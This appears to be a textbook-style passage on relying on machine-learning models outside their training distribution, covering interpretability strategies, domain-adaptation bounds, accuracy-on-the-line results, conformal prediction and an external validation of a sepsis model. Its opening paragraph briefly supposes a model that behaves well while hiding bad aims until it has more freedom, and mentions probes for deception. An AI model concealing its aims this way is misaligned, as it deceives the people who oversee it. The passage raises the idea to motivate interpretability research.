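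Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a network's mechanism can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it has good aims, or because it is hiding bad ones until it has more freedom.

The pragmatic and ambitious programmes are mainly research strategies. The pragmatic one resembles instrumentalism because its researchers judge methods by their usefulness, and the ambitious one resembles realism, but neither commits a researcher to that position. A pragmatic researcher can believe that a truth direction is real without needing to trace every computation behind it, and an ambitious researcher can regard every current account of a network as provisional while working on a better one. Williams and Drayson argued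 that, for models of the mind, describing a mechanism is different from believing the description.

Relying on proxy tasks and seeking full understanding carry different risks under distribution shift. A proxy task has its own distribution, so a probe that catches every known kind of deception may miss a new kind, just as the early-layer truth probes were almost perfect until they were tested on sentences containing "not". Full understanding should help here, because someone who knew that a direction tracked association could have predicted that it would reverse on negated sentences. But today's explanations are often simplifications, and those have also failed on new data. Even the explanation of a network with only 12,769 possible inputs has needed revision.

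Researchers could compare the two approaches by using each to make predictions before a shift. One team would study the bracket network's mechanism and predict which strings nested 15 deep the network will get wrong. Another would predict those errors from the network's record on shallower strings. If the mechanism gave better predictions in many such trials, even an instrumentalist would have a reason to do the extra work of studying it.

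## How far to rely on a regularity outside its training distribution

People who understand a network's mechanism and people who know only its track record both have to decide whether to use it on new data. Learning theory gives an upper bound on the error they risk, but part of that bound depends on information they seldom have beforehand.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that any rule f from a set of candidate rules F satisfies

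err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

Here P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. Half of the divergence d(P, Q) is the largest gap, over all pairs of candidate rules in F, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, err_P + err_Q, that any single rule in F can reach. The full theorem adds a small term for sampling error.

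Suppose a tumour classifier mislabels 5% of slides at its home hospital. The largest gap comes from two rules that disagree on 10% of slides there and 30% at a new hospital, so half the divergence is 0.20. The best joint rule mislabels 1% of slides at each hospital, so λ is 0.02. Then

err_Q(f) ≤ 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27

To illustrate the proof, suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of slides at the hospital where it was trained, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1%. The two then disagree on at most 6% of slides there. Suppose also that they can disagree on at most 20 percentage points more at the new hospital, or 26%. If the joint rule is wrong on 1% of slides at the new hospital too, the classifier is wrong on at most 27%.

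Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell which of the two distributions an input came from, and the better it did, the larger the divergence. They tested this on a model that sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. With clothing reviews as the new data, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews was already well above one half, so the limit was too loose to rule out a classifier that did worse than chance. The estimate was still useful for comparison, since training on more distant kinds of product led to more errors.

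Estimating λ is harder, because err_Q requires correct labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of those labels would not need a classifier from elsewhere. They ignored λ for the reviews because they expected a rule based on words of praise and complaint to work for any product. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowledge of English rather than from an estimate of λ.

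In the invented figures for pneumonia patients with asthma, the divergence is zero because the patients are the same under both policies, but λ is large. A rule that predicts survival for all of them is wrong for 5% under the old policy and 25% under the new one. The only other candidate, predicting that they all die, does far worse, so λ is 0.05 + 0.25, or 0.30. No one could have learned this from the records before seeing how these patients fared at home.

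Covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same, is a milder assumption but not enough to replace λ, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. A version of their example uses a blood test and rules that call everyone below some cut-off sick. The training patients have results of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99, and all are healthy. The new patients have results of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 98, and all are sick. No result occurs in both groups, so P(Y|X) need not have changed. Any range of results contains almost the same share of each group, so half the divergence is only 0.02. But a cut-off that is right about every training patient is wrong about at least 98% of the new ones, and λ is 0.98.

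The example is contrived, but the theorem applies to every method that learns from labelled cases drawn from P and unlabelled cases drawn from Q. Under covariate shift, neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success. Anyone who extrapolates therefore relies on some assumption about what stays the same, and these labelled and unlabelled cases cannot confirm that assumption.

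### Accuracy on the line

An instrumentalist can look for such an assumption in the past performance of many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on data like their training data and on data that differed from it. For many pairs of datasets, when they plotted one accuracy against the other, models ranging from old methods such as nearest neighbours to deep networks fell almost exactly on a single line. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the same line.

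The line appears after a change of scale. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P)

With invented values of a = 0 and b = 0.7, a model that is 84.1% accurate in distribution is 75.8% accurate out of distribution, and one that is 97.7% accurate in distribution drops to 91.9% out of distribution. The better model still loses accuracy, but by a predictable amount.

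How well the line fits depends heavily on the shift. In this table, R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A fresh collection made in much the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A fresh collection made in much the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
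| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same kind of images with random noise added | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between a model's accuracy on breast cancer tissue slides from familiar hospitals and its accuracy on slides from a new one. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and heavily altering the training images only reduced it. This result should worry a hospital most, because the shift came largely from ordinary differences in staining and imaging.

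Even a line that closely fits models' accuracies on the training distribution and in a new environment has limited use. Researchers must first test several models on labelled data from the new environment to fit the line. They can then use it to predict another model's accuracy there from its accuracy on the training distribution, which helps in choosing between models. To predict accuracy in a third environment, they must assume that the same line holds there. Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple mathematical model if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. An attacker who chooses the shift after studying the classifiers breaks this condition.

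Later work found that shortcuts can bend or reverse the line relating in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes an experiment in which models had to distinguish things found in the air from things found on land. The researchers varied how strongly the correct answer correlated with whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. The stronger the correlation in training, the more the line curved. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when many training labels were wrong in sets of coloured digits and satellite images, models that did better in distribution did worse out of distribution. On the satellite images, the usual trend returned when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels. A developer who didn't know about the wrong labels and picked the model with the best held-out score would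 have tended to pick a worse one for the new data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A user can let a classifier answer only when the input looks familiar and send everything else to a person, instead of predicting how accurate the classifier will be on new data. A detector gives each input a score and rejects inputs whose scores pass a threshold. The score may be the classifier's confidence, the distance from the input to the nearest training cases in the network's internal representation (as in the prediction score for lymph-node slides), or the probability that a separate model assigns to the input. This approach relies on the assumption that whatever makes the classifier fail also makes the input look unusual to the detector.

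A model that estimates how probable an input is can give high probabilities to inputs unlike its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. A detector that rejected improbable pictures would have accepted the house numbers.

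Even when a detector works, refusing an input is safe only if somebody is there to deal with it. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) mentions a system for finding diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It had matched specialists in development, but in Thai clinics it could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting. According to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in its first six months. This spared patients an unreliable answer, but clinics then had to retake the pictures or refer people to a specialist elsewhere.

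A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect concept shift, because the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, when a hospital changes its admission policy, a patient with asthma has the same record the day before and the day after, but the patient's likely outcome may differ.

### Conformal prediction with reweighting

Conformal prediction is a way to attach a margin of error to any model's predictions, however the model works. This makes it an almost ideal tool for an instrumentalist. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay:

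1. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose records played no part in training.
2. It records how many days each prediction was off by and sorts these errors.
3. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th smallest error, which might be three days.
4. It gives each new patient a range from three days below the prediction to three days above it.

If the new patient is a random draw from the same distribution as the 99, the range contains the true length of stay at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide.

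Now suppose that 80% of patients at this hospital are under 65, and that the three-day range covers 98% of them and 58% of older patients. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58%, or 90%. At a second hospital, where only 20% are under 65, the same range covers just 66%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct this by giving each past patient a weight:

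w(x) = probability of x under Q / probability of x under P

Here younger patients get a weight of 0.25 and older ones a weight of 4. The hospital then uses the weighted errors to choose a range wide enough to cover 90% of the second hospital's patients. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 past patients with these weights provide about as much information as 308 with equal weights.

The guarantee requires correct weights, past records of every kind of patient who will appear, and an unchanged P(Y|X). If the second hospital discharges older patients sooner, weighting by age cannot correct the ranges. With the asthma rule, the patients are the same under both policies, so every weight is 1 and the correction changes nothing. Reweighting the training cases can also make a learned rule worse. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look alike in the available data, but reweighting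 greatly improves the rule for one task and ruins it for the other.

### Mechanisms, varied shifts and interventions

A realist wants a reason to expect a regularity to continue outside the tested range. A known mechanism is the best reason available, and it also shows where to stop relying on the regularity. For example, checking a mercury thermometer only between 0 and 100 °C doesn't show how far outside that range it works. But someone who knows that it works by the expansion of a liquid, and that mercury freezes at about −39 °C, can trust it through a London winter but not through a winter at the South Pole.

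This works only if the account is right and nothing else that matters has changed, such as the supply of teachers in the case of smaller classes. Knowing only part of a mechanism may also be a poor substitute for data. In the regression with two inputs, keeping only the causal input protected against a reversal but reduced accuracy under many milder shifts.

Where nobody knows the mechanism, a realist can look for regularities that have survived many different shifts. The number of environments then matters more than the number of cases. Suppose a regularity has held at all of k hospitals, picked at random from those where people might use it. With 95% confidence, the share of hospitals where it fails is below

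1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For ten hospitals this is 26%, no matter how many patients each supplies. Getting it below 5% takes 59 hospitals without a failure. Hospitals that share their data are rarely a random sample, and they may all care for patients in the same way, as the 78 in the pneumonia study probably did. A realist should therefore choose a few hospitals that differ in ways likely to matter rather than many similar ones.

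Intervention tests create such differences deliberately. Researchers can recolour a slide and see whether the diagnosis changes. Freiesleben and Grote describe a similar check on a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead, in which investigators manipulated diagnostic markers to see how the predictions responded. These tests assume that the edit changes only what the researcher meant to change. If recolouring also blurred the edges of cells, a changed diagnosis would not show that the model relies on colour.

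What researchers intervene on also matters. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record shows how the model uses that entry, but not what happens to a person with asthma who goes home. Finding that out requires comparing patients who received different care. Grote and colleagues make the related point that testing whether a tool improves doctors' decisions ideally takes a randomised trial, since the model's accuracy alone doesn't show how doctors will act on its output.

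### What justifies relying on an opaque model

Most complaints that a model "is not robust" leave out what has to stay stable and under which changes. Freiesleben and Grote say that a claim of robustness has four parts: a target, such as accuracy; a modifier, such as the stain on a slide; a domain, which is the range of changes to the modifier; and a tolerance, which is how much the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

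distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α for every m in the domain

where α is the tolerance. "Accurate to within three points for any stain between these two shades" is a claim that a laboratory can test. No model is robust over every domain, because there is always some distribution on which it does badly.

This demand differs from an estimate of average performance. Suppose a clinic uses three kinds of camera and can tolerate a loss of five points of accuracy on any of them. The model loses one point on each of the two cameras that take 99% of the pictures, and 12 points on the third. The expected loss is only about 1.1 points, but the model isn't robust across the clinic's cameras, which matters to patients photographed with the third.

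Freiesleben and Grote call machine learning an instrumentalist approach, in which capturing a subject's structure is valuable only as far as it improves prediction. But their definition of robustness concerns what would happen if someone changed the stain or the camera, which is a causal question about the model and its surroundings. An instrumentalist can answer it by testing, without a theory of tumours, but needs to know enough about hospitals to choose the range of changes to test.

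In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what could entitle scientists to believe a deep learning model. He argues that a good record on held-out data is not enough, because models with equal records can behave differently in use and because many real datasets contain a lot of rare events. He then considers two more familiar kinds of trust.

Scientists trust some instruments because a physical process connects them to the world. Galileo didn't know the optics that explained his telescope, but light passed through its lenses in the same way each time, so careful tests could establish when it worked. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, depend on equations and approximations that people can justify separately. Duede argues that a trained network belongs to neither group. Its output comes from a learned function. No physical law makes that function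 match the world, and nobody can state the principles it applies.

Trust in experts is no better a model for relying on a network. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody can check the proof. Such trust must ultimately rest on a person who has seen the reasons. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could inspect them. Current explanation methods mostly estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly, which is not a reason for the output.

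The comparison with instruments is more useful than Duede allows. A camera, a computer and a fixed network also form a physical chain, which we can test as Galileo tested his telescope. The main difficulty is predicting how the network will behave on cases between those tested. A mercury thermometer that is right at 20 °C and 80 °C will be nearly right at 50 °C because mercury expands smoothly, but a network that is right about two photographs may be wrong about one that looks to us like something in between. Its users therefore need either to test more closely spaced cases or to have some knowledge of what the network computes.

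Duede thinks deep learning needs a new kind of justification, and that experiments on the models themselves are a promising start. He doesn't conclude that reliance is unjustified. Grote and colleagues object that he does not explain what the new justification would involve beyond better interpretability tools. They discuss an alternative called computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed for simulations. On this view, users can trust an opaque model if it has passed formal checks and tests under varied conditions, has a good history of use, and has the confidence of relevant experts. Grote and colleagues find it ambitious but incomplete, because deep learning lacks the theory that formal checks would need. The other safeguards depend on settled standards for judging evidence, which introducing a model into a court or clinic often disrupts.

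They also report Stefan Buijsman's (2023) proposal that a method of forming beliefs needs to be reliable only in a local range of circumstances, provided the range is wide enough that a correct answer isn't an accident. The proposal fits provisional reliance well, but Grote and colleagues point out that it is harder to apply to large language models, because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the test questions, and nobody can say exactly where its training distribution ends. For these models, a user has to define the range by the task and the conditions of use.

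### Matching reliance to the evidence

The following table is this reference's own summary. It sorts regularities by the evidence behind them, and one regularity can belong in several rows.

| Evidence for the regularity | Permitted scope | What to monitor | When to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested only in distribution | New cases from the same sources, handled in the same way | The mix of inputs, the equipment and working practices, and errors on a regular labelled sample | At any known change in source, equipment or policy, until someone has tested again |
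| Tested under named shifts | Those shifts, up to the size tested | Whether conditions stay within the tested range, and the error in each environment separately | When conditions leave that range, or when the error in one environment exceeds the agreed tolerance |
| Backed by a causal account | Settings where the cause operates and the account's other conditions hold, including untested ones | Those conditions, and outcomes for the first cases in each new setting | When a condition fails, or when predictions fail where the account implies that they should hold |
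| Located in the model's computation | No wider than the other evidence allows | Whether the located part still drives the output on new inputs | When changing that part no longer has the expected effect, drop the explanation and rely only on the other evidence |

Knowing where a regularity is represented in a model helps people choose better tests and predict errors. It does not by itself justify relying on the regularity in more situations, because a perfectly understood rule can still be wrong about the world. The explanation also needs to be tested under shift, because explanations can fail there too, as the truth probes did on statements containing "not".

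The asthma rule belongs in the first row, since the Pittsburgh team tested it on patients from the same hospitals and months. Doctors' explanation for it also puts it in the third, but there the causal account makes the scope narrower. It names a condition, that patients with asthma go straight to intensive care, and someone can monitor that condition directly. With the invented death rates of 5% in intensive care and 25% at home, if a share p of these patients goes to intensive care, the death rate is

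0.05p + 0.25(1 − p)

An insurer that can tolerate a true rate of 7% should withdraw the rule when p falls below 90%. Waiting for deaths to reveal the change would be slower and less certain, because a rise from 5% to 7% among 100 such patients a year means only two more expected deaths, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The rule also belongs in the fourth row, because anyone could read it in the model, but being readable did not make it any safer to use for admissions.

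### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019.

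| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| AUC at Michigan Medicine | 0.63 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Stays with sepsis that the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Stays that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% |

Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but they were only 7% of all patients with sepsis.

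The fall in AUC can't all be due to distribution shift. Wong and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's and counted only warnings issued before sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, but by then doctors may already have suspected sepsis and started to act. The health news site STAT reported in 2022, in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, that Epic was changing its definition of onset, making the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis largely because a doctor already suspects an infection. Like low mortality among patients with asthma, it reflects the care as well as the patient's condition.

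By the table's standard, Epic's evidence supported using the model at hospitals like the original three, for the purpose Epic had tested. At any other hospital, the sensible first step was to run the model without showing anyone its alerts and compare them with later diagnoses. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day, so within two weeks it would have had 100, enough to estimate the share the model detects to within about nine percentage points and to see that it was missing most cases. This silent test also avoids the problem of λ, because the hospital collects labels from the new distribution.

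A successful trial would have justified using the alerts under the hospital's practices at the time. The hospital would still have had to monitor how often the alerts fired and how many cases they missed, and to test them again if doctors changed when they ordered antibiotics. Using the alerts could cause that change, since a doctor who responds to one may order antibiotics earlier.

### Can an instrumentalist extrapolate at all?

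An instrumentalist can have grounds for using a model outside the data it was fitted to. Instrumentalists withhold belief only from what a theory says about unobservable things, and next year's deaths, for example, are observable. Suppose a hospital group has moved a model to 40 new sites and the model's accuracy has dropped badly at two of them. If the 41st site resembles the others, that record is evidence about how well the model will predict there, even if the group has no view about why the model works.

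The objection has more force when a change has no precedent. A hospital sending pneumonia patients with asthma home for the first time could not have predicted the outcome from any record of past transfers. Even then, the realist's reason for caution concerned treatments and deaths, which doctors can observe, so an instrumentalist about electrons could accept it too. Where the mechanism involves things nobody can observe, the instrumentalist can still use the theory as a predictive tool, but she has less reason than the realist to trust its predictions and should test them more before acting on them.

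### Does belief in structure breed overconfidence?

Astronomers looked for Vulcan because they trusted Newton's law, and a hospital that thinks it has found a fact about ageing may stop checking its predictions. People can also easily invent a mechanism once they know that a regularity exists. If a developer can explain equally well why a feature would raise the risk and why it would lower it, the explanation is no reason to extend the model's use.

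In the pneumonia study, however, a belief about mechanism made people more careful. The asthma rule had an excellent record, but doctors distrusted it because they knew how pneumonia patients with asthma fare without care. People can also be overconfident in a model without believing that it has captured true structure. A hospital that installed the sepsis model because of its reported AUC could expect too much of it without knowing what it had learned.

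A realist can guard against the danger by writing down, before the model is deployed, which conditions the causal account requires and which results would count against it. Someone other than the developer should then check both. If the realist can't name any such result, a hospital can't use her belief to decide when to stop using the model, and it should keep to the range in which the model has been tested.
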